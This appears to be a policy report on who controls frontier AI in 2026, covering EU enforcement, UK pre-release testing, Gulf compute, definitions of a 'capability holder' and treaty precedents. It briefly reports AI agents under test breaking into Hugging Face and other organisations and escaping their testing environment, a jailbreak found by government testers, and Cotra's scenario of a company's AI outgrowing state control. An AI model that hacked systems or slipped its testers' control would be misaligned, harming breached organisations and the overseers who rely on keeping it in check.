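The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew. The AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal questions, according to a Euronews article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There is no public sign yet of a formal evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

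Evaluating a frontier model takes experts and secure machines. The Commission has a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and is building its own test environments. For now, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, as an open letter summarised by Uuk points out.

### A veto in one market

If the Commission ordered a model off the European market, the developer would lose sales there but could keep training and selling everywhere else. Italy did something similar in March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country but continued its research. Although OpenAI thought it was already obeying the law, it added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and restored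 the service about four weeks after blocking it.

A European demand could still affect users elsewhere. OpenAI can add a warning or a filter to its European service alone. But if the Commission wanted the model itself to refuse some task, OpenAI would have to retrain it, and it might prefer to sell one version everywhere rather than maintain two. It could also stay out of Europe. In 2024 Meta blamed unpredictable regulation when it withheld from the EU its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text.

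The Commission has less influence over what happens inside a laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations were being tested and were not on sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If the Act does not cover such models, the Commission could do little about a dangerous one until its developer offered it in Europe.

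The EU also wants access to models from the companies it regulates. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the EU access to a model for cyber defence, while Anthropic had not yet discussed access. Officials who restrict a company's model therefore have to consider whether the company will share its next one.

### Whose permission do British testers need?

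The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. It did so as early as 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). British law doesn't require developers to cooperate, and in September 2026 it became clear that the institute also needed the goodwill of American officials.

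On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a US official explaining that "they're American companies".

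The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute would again test the latest models before release, a change he had reportedly lobbied for (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

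The institute's findings have led developers to repair safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response. OpenAI said the same month that the institute had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports and that it had fixed some of the problems. The companies chose to act on these findings, and there is no public record of the institute delaying a release. The institute is more independent when it tests open-weight models, because it can download them without asking the developer or the White House.

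### Does the Gulf control what it hosts?

Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reports that the first advanced American AI chips reached the UAE in May 2026, under safeguards that the two governments oversee jointly, and that the first 200 megawatts of the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi were due soon afterwards. A cluster of 100,000 processors needs less than 200 megawatts, so the first part alone could support a frontier training run.

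American officials decide who may receive the chips. A rule of July 2026 gave the UAE nearly the same status as the closest US allies, but kept the licence requirement for most buyers there. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the exceptions: Emirati government agencies, eight American companies, and the Emirati firms G42 and Core42. The two Emirati firms lose their exemption after 270 days unless they become "U.S. companies" or win a separate approval. The rule sets the deadline at 10 April 2027, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much* (2026) gives the date as 6 April, and adds that the rule does not explain how a firm would become an American company.

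The UAE still has considerable physical power over the data centres it hosts. Its officials could cut a data centre's electricity within minutes or seize its machines, even if the American operator objected. But seized chips would soon fall behind newer ones, and the United States could stop further deliveries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion of the agency's controls. The UAE can therefore threaten to shut down or seize the data centres, but it could probably carry out that threat only once.

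Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute is more optimistic about the Gulf's position. He told EnterpriseAM that American hyperscalers and the Gulf were becoming locked in to each other, and that the region would gain autonomy as it became part of America's computing system. This is plausible if American companies come to depend on Gulf electricity. For now, the UAE depends on the United States more than the reverse, because other countries also have land and power, while no rival's chips yet match Nvidia's for training.

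Hosting also exposes the UAE to attack. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones there, and six months later Amazon said it could not recover data stored in only one of them. A state that runs its public services from such a data centre needs a backup elsewhere. Estonia keeps copies of government databases in Luxembourg, in a data centre that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has a similar arrangement yet.

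Investment gives the UAE even less control than hosting does. Its fund MGX helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, but no Gulf investor held as much as 5% of the company, the threshold for disclosure in its October share prospectus.

### Who owns a local data centre?

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, who study computing infrastructure, examine sovereignty at three levels: the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that supplies its AI chips. A country can have more sovereignty at one level than at another. The Abu Dhabi campus, for example, is on Emirati soil but will run mainly on American chips.

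Oxford University data that *The New York Times* published in June 2025 show how much the second level matters. American companies operated 87 AI computing hubs around the world, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Many countries therefore had local machines controlled by a foreign company that had to obey another government, while others had no local machines. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of cloud chips that divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

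A country without a leading developer can still decide which AI services its ministries buy and what data they may send abroad. It can also forbid particular uses of AI, but it would struggle to replace a service if a foreign company or government withdrew it.

### What national programmes have bought

Governments call their efforts to reduce this dependence "sovereign AI". Woodward and Rogoyski compare several programmes, some of which include private or foreign investment:

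| Country or bloc | Reported money | Results or plans | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion spent at home and abroad since early 2024 | Falcon models; Abu Dhabi campus | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned | Arabic-language models; 2.2 gigawatts of data centres planned | American technology rules |
| EU | €200 billion target | Four or five sites planned, with about 100,000 processors each | Imported chips |
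| UK | £2 billion for public computing power | Isambard-AI supercomputer; open-weight model due in late 2026 | American frontier models |
| India | No total given | Sarvam models for Indian languages | Foreign capital and chips |

About 70% of the national projects in the index they use have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

Some countries have trained models of their own. The UAE's Falcon 180B was among the largest open-weight models when it came out in 2023, but its developers trained it on Amazon's cloud. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, released in 2025, on a public supercomputer in Switzerland. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

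6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is about a sixteenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which California's main duties on developers begin.

Mistral, a private French company, is Europe's best-known AI developer. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, with ASML as the largest investor. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round, roughly thirty times as much.

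Good measurements of how far national models trail the frontier are lacking, but computing power gives a rough idea. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. If algorithms keep halving the necessary computing power every eight months, a thirtyfold gap takes about 4.9 halvings to close:

log<sub>2</sub>(30) × 8 months ≈ 39 months

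A model trained on all of Isambard-AI would therefore be a little over three years behind. This estimate assumes similar chips, a training run of the same length and builders as skilled as those at the leading companies. Newer chips or learning from other developers' models would shorten the lag, and inexperience would lengthen it.

A country can get within months of the frontier by adapting someone else's open-weight model. For most governments this is a better use of money than training a weaker model from scratch. But it leaves them dependent on foreign developers, most of them Chinese, for the next version.

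### Woodward and Rogoyski's layers

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the June cut-off proved a foreign government could withdraw it within days. Training frontier models at home is out of reach for most states because the cost keeps multiplying and money alone can't buy the leading laboratories' know-how. They recommend several partial protections instead:

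- agreements with producer states that provide published criteria, advance notice and exceptions for allies
- domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars
- open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs, for less than $10 million each
- independent testing and skilled staff, for tens of millions of dollars a year
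- computing power shared with other countries
- basic cyber security, such as installing updates and protecting passwords.

They also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. The reserve should consist of stored weights and enough machines to run them, because a foreign government could also block a download site or a hosted service. Organisations should practise switching to it.

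The stored copy is the strongest part of this plan, but it goes out of date, so it protects a country better against a sudden cut-off than against a long one. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a model behind the frontier is "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better.

The agreements with producer states are the weakest part. The British institute had worked with American developers for years but lost access to new models after a White House request. It regained access within weeks, which suggests diplomacy can help after a cut-off. A written guarantee might have brought earlier notice, but the UK would have had no obvious way to enforce it against a US government that cited national security.

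Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse measures that have worked. They are answering the objection that June 2026 was an aberration, since access returned within weeks and American companies want foreign customers. The hold on British testing three months later supports their argument, although it was a request rather than an export order and affected testers rather than ordinary customers.

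### Could a region build its own?

Countries that can't afford frontier development alone might manage it together. Each site in the EU's plan would be about as large as the usual frontier cluster. Five such clusters, at up to $5 billion each, would cost at most $25 billion, a small part of the EU's €200 billion target. The EU could also offer researchers a large shared project and give the resulting model a large market. Gulf states are each building their own infrastructure, and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told EnterpriseAM that their governments would need to treat their investments as a shared regional project.

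This is a serious answer, at least on cost, to the claim that frontier training is out of reach. But separate European consortia are to lead the planned sites. Even if the consortia worked together, their machines would have fewer chips in total than the roughly 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski give for xAI's Colossus 2. If they trained separate models, the EU would lose much of the benefit of pooling. The EU would also need the United States to keep supplying chips for a project meant to reduce its dependence on the United States.

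Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, shows that such a joint project can succeed. European governments approved its development in 2002, and it began offering services in 2016. The delay was tolerable because satellite positioning was still useful by then. A frontier model is out of date within months, so a European laboratory would have to match the leaders' pace as well as their spending. Shared computing power and testing are more realistic for now, and they would still be useful if a joint frontier model failed.

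A shared laboratory would also have a host state. If it were in France, French law would apply to its staff and machines, and Poland would depend on France much as it now depends on the United States, unless a treaty limited what the French government could do.

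## Should "capability holder" mean the builder or the party that can coerce it?

A body that gave seats to the holders of frontier AI capability would first have to decide whether Anthropic or the US government held Fable 5. Anthropic would have the stronger claim if "holder" meant the party that built the model, and the government would if it meant the party that could coerce the builder. Owners of scarce inputs such as chips also have a claim, as does anyone who could make a rule unworkable by refusing to follow it.

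### Four definitions and six cases

The four definitions below, and the comparisons that use them, are this report's own analysis.

- Builder test: a party counts if it can lead the production of the next frontier model, with its own staff and whatever it can buy or rent in the ordinary way.
- Coercion test: a party counts if it can lawfully stop, restrict or compel a builder against the builder's will, quickly enough to matter.
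- Input test: a party counts if it owns something that other parties need to build frontier models and can't replace within a year.
- Refusal test: a party counts, for one particular rule, if the rule would fail once that party refused to comply, even though everybody else did what they could to enforce it.

The tests need these qualifications. No developer could build a frontier model using only what it owns, so the builder test has to allow for buying and renting. Without the word "lawfully", whoever struck Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026 would pass the coercion test. Without the clause about enforcement, every company would pass the refusal test for every rule, because any company can refuse a rule that nobody enforces.

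| | Builder | Coercion | Input | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Only if the United States can't or won't compel it |
| Nvidia | No | No | For OpenAI, but not for Google | Rarely |
| United States | No | Yes, over American developers | No | Yes, for most rules |
| Netherlands | No | No | No, since ASML owns the machines | Only for rules that must last for years |
| European Union | No | In its own market | No | For rules on sales in Europe |
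| Moonshot AI, which publishes its weights | Nearly | No | No | Before publication, if China can't or won't compel it |

Defining the capability holder as the builder leaves out the US government, which took Fable 5 away from its builder's customers. The definition also needs a limit on how far a builder's models can trail the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the first closed model with the same score, so Moonshot would count as a frontier builder under a three-month limit but not a one-month limit. Developers near the limit would lobby over where it is set.

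If "capability holder" means any party that can coerce the builder, the United States qualifies, but so do Italy and the EU, which can block a model in their own markets but can't make OpenAI stop training. This definition also treats the power to stop a builder the same as the power to compel it to act. American officials stopped Fable 5 within hours, but they never got Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's clause in the procurement dispute.

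Nvidia passes the input test only for developers who depend on its chips, which Google does not. TSMC has a stronger claim because it makes chips for nearly everyone. A power company might also have a stronger claim if a data centre can't replace its grid connection within a year. The Netherlands and the United States fail the test because they license chips and machines that companies own. Both would pass if the power to license counted as ownership, but the input test would then be a second, looser coercion test.

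The refusal test comes closest to what a rule-maker wants to know, but the list of parties it identifies changes with the rule, so it can't be used to decide who sits on a permanent body. It also gives companies and governments a reason to exaggerate how hard they would resist.

### Why several parties can stop what none can build alone

A frontier model needs the consent of a developer (D), an owner of computing power (C) and a host state (H), although the state usually consents by doing nothing. All three must agree before anyone can build, and it follows that any one of them can prevent it:

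build = D **and** C **and** H

stop = (not D) **or** (not C) **or** (not H)

The same holds for running a closed model. In June the host state alone was enough to stop Fable 5. Amazon could have cut off a large part of Anthropic's computing power, and Anthropic could have withdrawn the model on its own. If stopping the model means the government holds the capability, then Amazon would have held it too had it stopped the model.

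A party's veto is weaker when another party can substitute for it. The Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power from 1954, gives a rough idea of how much weaker. The parties are assumed to agree one at a time, in random order, and a party's share of power is the fraction of orders in which its agreement completes the required set. If the set is one developer, one state and one cloud company, and there is only one of each, each has a third. With a second, interchangeable cloud company, there are 24 possible orders. A particular cloud company completes the set only when the developer and the state have agreed before it and its competitor has not, which happens in 2 of the 24. Each cloud company's share falls to 1/12, and the developer and the state have 5/12 each. With three cloud companies, each cloud company's share is 1/30.

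In practice, cloud companies are not interchangeable. Anthropic would have needed months to replace Amazon's campus in Indiana, and during that time Amazon's share would have been closer to a third than to a twelfth. A developer can't replace its host state unless it moves to another country.

The frontier as a whole is harder to stop than any one model, because it advances if any builder succeeds. The US government can halt Anthropic, and it can halt the other American developers with more orders, but DeepSeek and Moonshot would continue. Stopping every builder would require action by at least the United States and China.

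Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer stop the model's use, and stopping the model means stopping every holder separately. Suppose a thousand organisations have copies and each would delete its copy on request with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance that all would do so is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000.

### Whose cooperation do particular rules need?

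The refusal test only gives answers for actual rules, so it helps to apply it to four that governments might plausibly adopt.

| Rule | Who must comply | Who can compel them | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of large AI clusters report their size and main users | Cloud companies and other owners | The state where the cluster stands | A host state that declines to require reports |
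| No training above a set size for six months | Every frontier developer | The United States and China | Either of those two states |
| No release until a model passes set tests | Developers | Host states; the EU for sales in Europe | Any state that lets a capable developer publish untested weights |
| Developers guard weights against state-backed thieves | Developers, cloud companies and customers with copies | Host states | Anyone who holds a copy and is careless with it |

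For compute reporting, officials hardly need the developers. A cloud company that rents out 100,000 H100 chips for 29 days can calculate from its own records the most that its tenant could have done with them at 16-bit speed:

100,000 × (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second) × (2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

It wouldn't know whether the tenant was training one large model, training several small ones or serving customers. Nvidia's sales records would help officials find unreported clusters.

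A training pause needs many more parties if it rests on developers' promises than if governments order it. If six developers each had a 90% chance of keeping to it, and decided independently, the chance that all six would do so would be 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%. In practice, one developer's cheating would give the others a reason to resume training. The American and Chinese governments could order the pause instead, since all of the leading developers are in their countries. American chip controls could not replace Beijing's agreement, because Chinese developers would still have the chips they already own. Dutch control over lithography machines hardly matters over six months, since a machine delivered today would affect chip supply only much later. The EU would matter more once its planned computing clusters were running.

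Release conditions for closed models can differ between markets, so the EU can set its own without other countries' agreement. But open weights published in one country are available in all of them, so a rule on open weights is only as strict as the rules of the most permissive state with a developer able to publish such a model.

Weight security also depends on the weakest holder. If ten sites have a copy and each has a 5% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The host state can help with security as well as enforce it, because its intelligence agencies know things about foreign attackers that a company doesn't. An agreement not to steal weights would have to include the states that employ the thieves, even if some had never built a model.

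A developer can defeat a rule by refusing to comply only if its host state can't or won't compel it. In the United States at the end of 2026, the reason is more often unwillingness than inability. The president's order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licence for training or release, so an American developer that ignored an international pause might break no federal law. Much of American developers' power to defeat a rule therefore depends on the federal government choosing not to compel them.

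### Are the companies becoming sovereign?

Political scientists were arguing about this division of power before models like Fable 5 existed. In 2021 Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, published "The Technopolar Moment" in *Foreign Affairs*. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer summarises its argument that territorial states have directed world affairs for nearly 400 years and that the internet could end that system. His best example was the aftermath of the January riot at the US Capitol, when social media companies suspended President Trump's accounts. Bremmer concluded that the largest technology companies had "taken control of aspects of society, the economy, and national security" that used to belong to states alone.

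In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), the latter then running the developer Inflection AI, applied the idea to AI. They wrote that outside China a handful of companies controlled what models could do and who could use them, how and where. They predicted that for at least the next few years these companies would largely determine AI's course "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do". Less than three years later, officials in Washington decided who could use Fable 5. The prediction has held up better for training, which American developers still plan without asking anyone's permission.

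The main reply is that states remain in charge. Khanna and Srinivasan, in *The Rise of Web3*, report that the political scientist Stephen Walt gave Bremmer this answer, though they think technology is changing both companies and states. Those who hold Walt's view usually start by noting that companies have no courts, police or armies of their own. Anthropic relies on American law to protect its trade secrets, enforce its cloud contracts and punish anyone who steals its weights. When it thought the Pentagon had treated it unlawfully, it went to federal court.

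But states also depend on resources they don't own. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) notes that governments have answered technopolar claims with programmes for digital sovereignty, while still relying on data, computing resources and skilled people spread around the world. Bremmer has since shifted his emphasis to the "fusion" of technological and state power, in a later essay introduced by GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. The term fits the White House accord of September 2026 rather well, since the president and the heads of six companies signed it together.

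In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a state can draw power from private companies without owning them. Many networks grow unevenly until most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over the hubs can monitor the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the banking-message network, has been used in both ways. American officials used its records to trace terrorists' money after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law, after pressure from Washington. The Wilson Quarterly (2020) describes the result as giving a few countries vast powers of surveillance and coercion.

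Fable 5's servers were a hub of this kind. Anthropic's commercial success made the US government more powerful, because the more foreign customers relied on the model, the more the June order could take from them. The G7 Research Group saw the shutdown as a sign of how much the other G7 members depended on American AI. The export rules of November 2026 also create a panopticon effect, since some suppliers must now report to BIS every month on the chips they ship. The theory predicts that this power doesn't extend to Kimi K3, because the thousands of people with their own copies form a network without a hub.

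*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the practice as open to any "actor" that can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A company can therefore do it too, as Nvidia could by favouring some customers when chips are scarce. The state where such a hub is located can normally overrule the company's choice, so the state has the stronger position as long as it can enforce its laws.

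*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) asks whether a state could always coerce an AI company. Cotra argues that software developers already need AI to find flaws before attackers with AI do, and that armies and police forces may come to need it for defence in the same way. The leading companies are only a few months apart today, so no state has to rely on a single company. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, the same few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. For example, if some measure of capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 2<sup>3/4</sup>, or about 1.7. If the measure doubled every two weeks, the same lead would be worth a factor of about 64.

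Cotra argues that at that point, perhaps only the leading company's AI could protect anyone from that same AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would depend on agents loyal to someone else. Or the company could keep its best model to itself and use it to design weapons.

The argument depends on speed. A year into such a lead, a company would still run its model in data centres that the state could disconnect, and its staff would still be subject to the state's laws. But officials would have to notice in time, and the American framework gives them no general right to know about models that a company keeps for its own use. The June order came a week after Cotra's essay and doesn't refute it, because Anthropic then had close competitors and the government didn't depend on Fable 5 to defend itself.

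Cotra is interested in two remedies, both of which would need outside verification. One is to make companies sell any model they use internally. The other is to make them train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls against secret changes. The duty to sell would prevent a hidden lead, but it would put a dangerous hacking model on the market as soon as its developer's staff began using it. Selling it first to the government and vetted defenders would reduce that danger, but it would make the state one of the few parties with the best models.

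### What treaties did about bombs, rockets and chemicals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 comes closest to a legal definition of a capability holder. Article IX applies a builder test with a cutoff date, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met the test, and their status still carries privileges, including a veto over amendments to the treaty. India doesn't qualify because it first tested a device in 1974. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

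A cutoff date settles who counts as a capability holder, but it also freezes the list. If governments had drawn the line for AI at 1 January 2023, they would have left out xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose founders started them later that year. The nuclear criterion also relied on an explosion, which other states could detect from a distance. They can't detect a finished training run that way, and Anthropic had its internal Model 2 before outsiders heard of it.

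Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of the companies. Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by an object launched from its territory. The United States therefore answers to other states for the rockets SpaceX builds and launches. A treaty on this model would settle the dispute over Fable 5 by treating the host state as the party and the developer as its responsibility, but the United States would have to start authorising frontier development.

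The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 regulates private industry more closely. Article VII requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory, including through criminal law, from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do. Article VI requires states to declare certain civilian plants and open them to international inspectors. For example, a state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War that is now used to make plastics. Chemical companies discussed the plans with governments at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and some let officials try out inspections at their plants. The companies influenced the treaty's terms and accepted duties under it without becoming parties.

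The chemical treaty also rewards capability, but it credits that capability to states. Its Executive Council has 41 members, and 16 seats normally go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. Germany can therefore get a seat because of what BASF produces, although the company itself can't hold one. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute similarly reserves places on its board for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology.

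### What the companies have asked for

At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, five days after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the leaders, "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules" (TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities" to AI giants*). He also suggested a forum of democratic countries to set standards for advanced models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that, according to OpenAI, Canada's prime minister compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. OpenAI also hoped that common standards would help other countries keep access to frontier models.

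In July Altman proposed that the forum be American-led, bring together governments, independent experts and others, and share the technology with countries and companies that followed its rules. He said it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). A more detailed OpenAI proposal on 21 September was milder. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026), the standards would cover human oversight, incident reporting and how to measure how much AI research a company had automated. They would not be licences or require review before release, and each government would decide whether to adopt them. OpenAI wanted the drafters to consult developers of both open and closed models.

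Two days later Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and belonged with accountable governments (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)). Amodei told the Council that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone" (Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026)). He suggested narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with better evaluations and common tests for misuse and loss of control (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). Delangue thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

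None of the three is reported to have asked for a vote. People from outside government normally brief the Council under rule 39 of its procedure, which lets it invite anyone competent to supply information. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had spoken at the Council's first meeting on AI. Clark (2023), in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, named the political power that comes with developing AI as one of its two central problems.

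Bremmer and Suleyman want companies to attend summits as parties and sign agreements because, they argue, rules that leave out "the real agents of AI power" are bound to fail. Companies would not have the same rights as states, which would keep the final veto. Bremmer and Suleyman would also include scientists, trade unions and civil society groups, and they warn governments against letting companies capture the process.

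### From being needed to having a vote

Governments can secure a developer's cooperation without giving it a vote. So even if a rule on frontier models would fail without Anthropic's cooperation, and the rule-makers must therefore secure it, it doesn't follow that Anthropic should vote on the rule. Income tax would be very hard to collect if employers refused to deduct it from wages, but employers get no seats in parliament for deducting it. Parliament consults them about the forms and fines them if they don't pay.

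Needing developers' help is a reason to consult them. They know which tests a model can cheat on and how long a repair takes. In the Fable 5 episode, for example, Anthropic could build the new classifier and the Commerce Department couldn't. Needing their help is an even stronger reason to impose binding duties on them, because a rule that depends on Anthropic is worthless if Anthropic may ignore it. A company's signature can also be useful where its host state declines to legislate, because it gives outsiders a public promise to check the company's conduct against.

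A vote needs some further reason, and international law supplies one for states. A treaty generally binds only the states that agree to it, so those who want China to observe a pause must get its consent. Anthropic's consent isn't necessary in the same way, because Congress can bind the company without it. If a developer became too powerful for its government to bind, as Cotra fears, the practical case for giving it a vote would be stronger. But it would then get a vote because nobody could hold it to account, which would show other companies the advantage of escaping control.

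The other usual reason for favoring states is that governments speak for populations, although many do so without free elections. China's developers, for example, answer to a state that its citizens can't vote out. A vote given to Meta would mostly represent Mark Zuckerberg, and Meta's users would have no say in it.

The companies' self-interest is a reason to be cautious about their advice, but not to ignore it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the standards offer "obviously self-serving", since global companies profit from having the same rules everywhere. It recommends accepting the offer only if government and civil society help write the standards and somebody enforces them. Its models for this are the Financial Action Task Force, which blacklists countries that tolerate money laundering, and the Basel III rules on bank capital, which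 national regulators enforce. OpenAI's September proposal falls short of this because a government could decline to adopt the standards.

Some of what the companies ask for would cost them money. For example, Amodei's June proposal for independent assessment of models would let governments block or reverse a release, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). Such a system could still favour Anthropic, which can afford the assessments, over a smaller competitor. At the Security Council, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disputed a premise behind many of the industry's requests, that competition leaves the companies no choice. He said the race was "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves" (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). ABC News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models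 in the days since their chief executives called for a slower pace.

Private parties do vote in one international body, the International Labour Organization. Each country sends four delegates to its annual conference, two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers, and each delegate votes separately. This is the best precedent for a developer's vote, but a limited one. The employers' delegate represents employers in general, a workers' delegate provides a counterweight, and a convention binds no country until its government ratifies it. An AI version would need a delegate for the people affected by AI models, and it isn't obvious who could choose that delegate.

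A simpler arrangement could be modelled on the chemical treaty. The United States and China could have reserved seats on a council because their developers lead the world, and other countries could elect the remaining members. Every member state would have one vote in a wider conference, so a country whose hospitals had lost Fable 5 overnight would have a say. Anthropic and Moonshot would give evidence and open their records to inspectors, and their own countries' laws would require them to comply with the result. The United States would have to agree to this. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that, the day before the Security Council met, Trump told the General Assembly he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.
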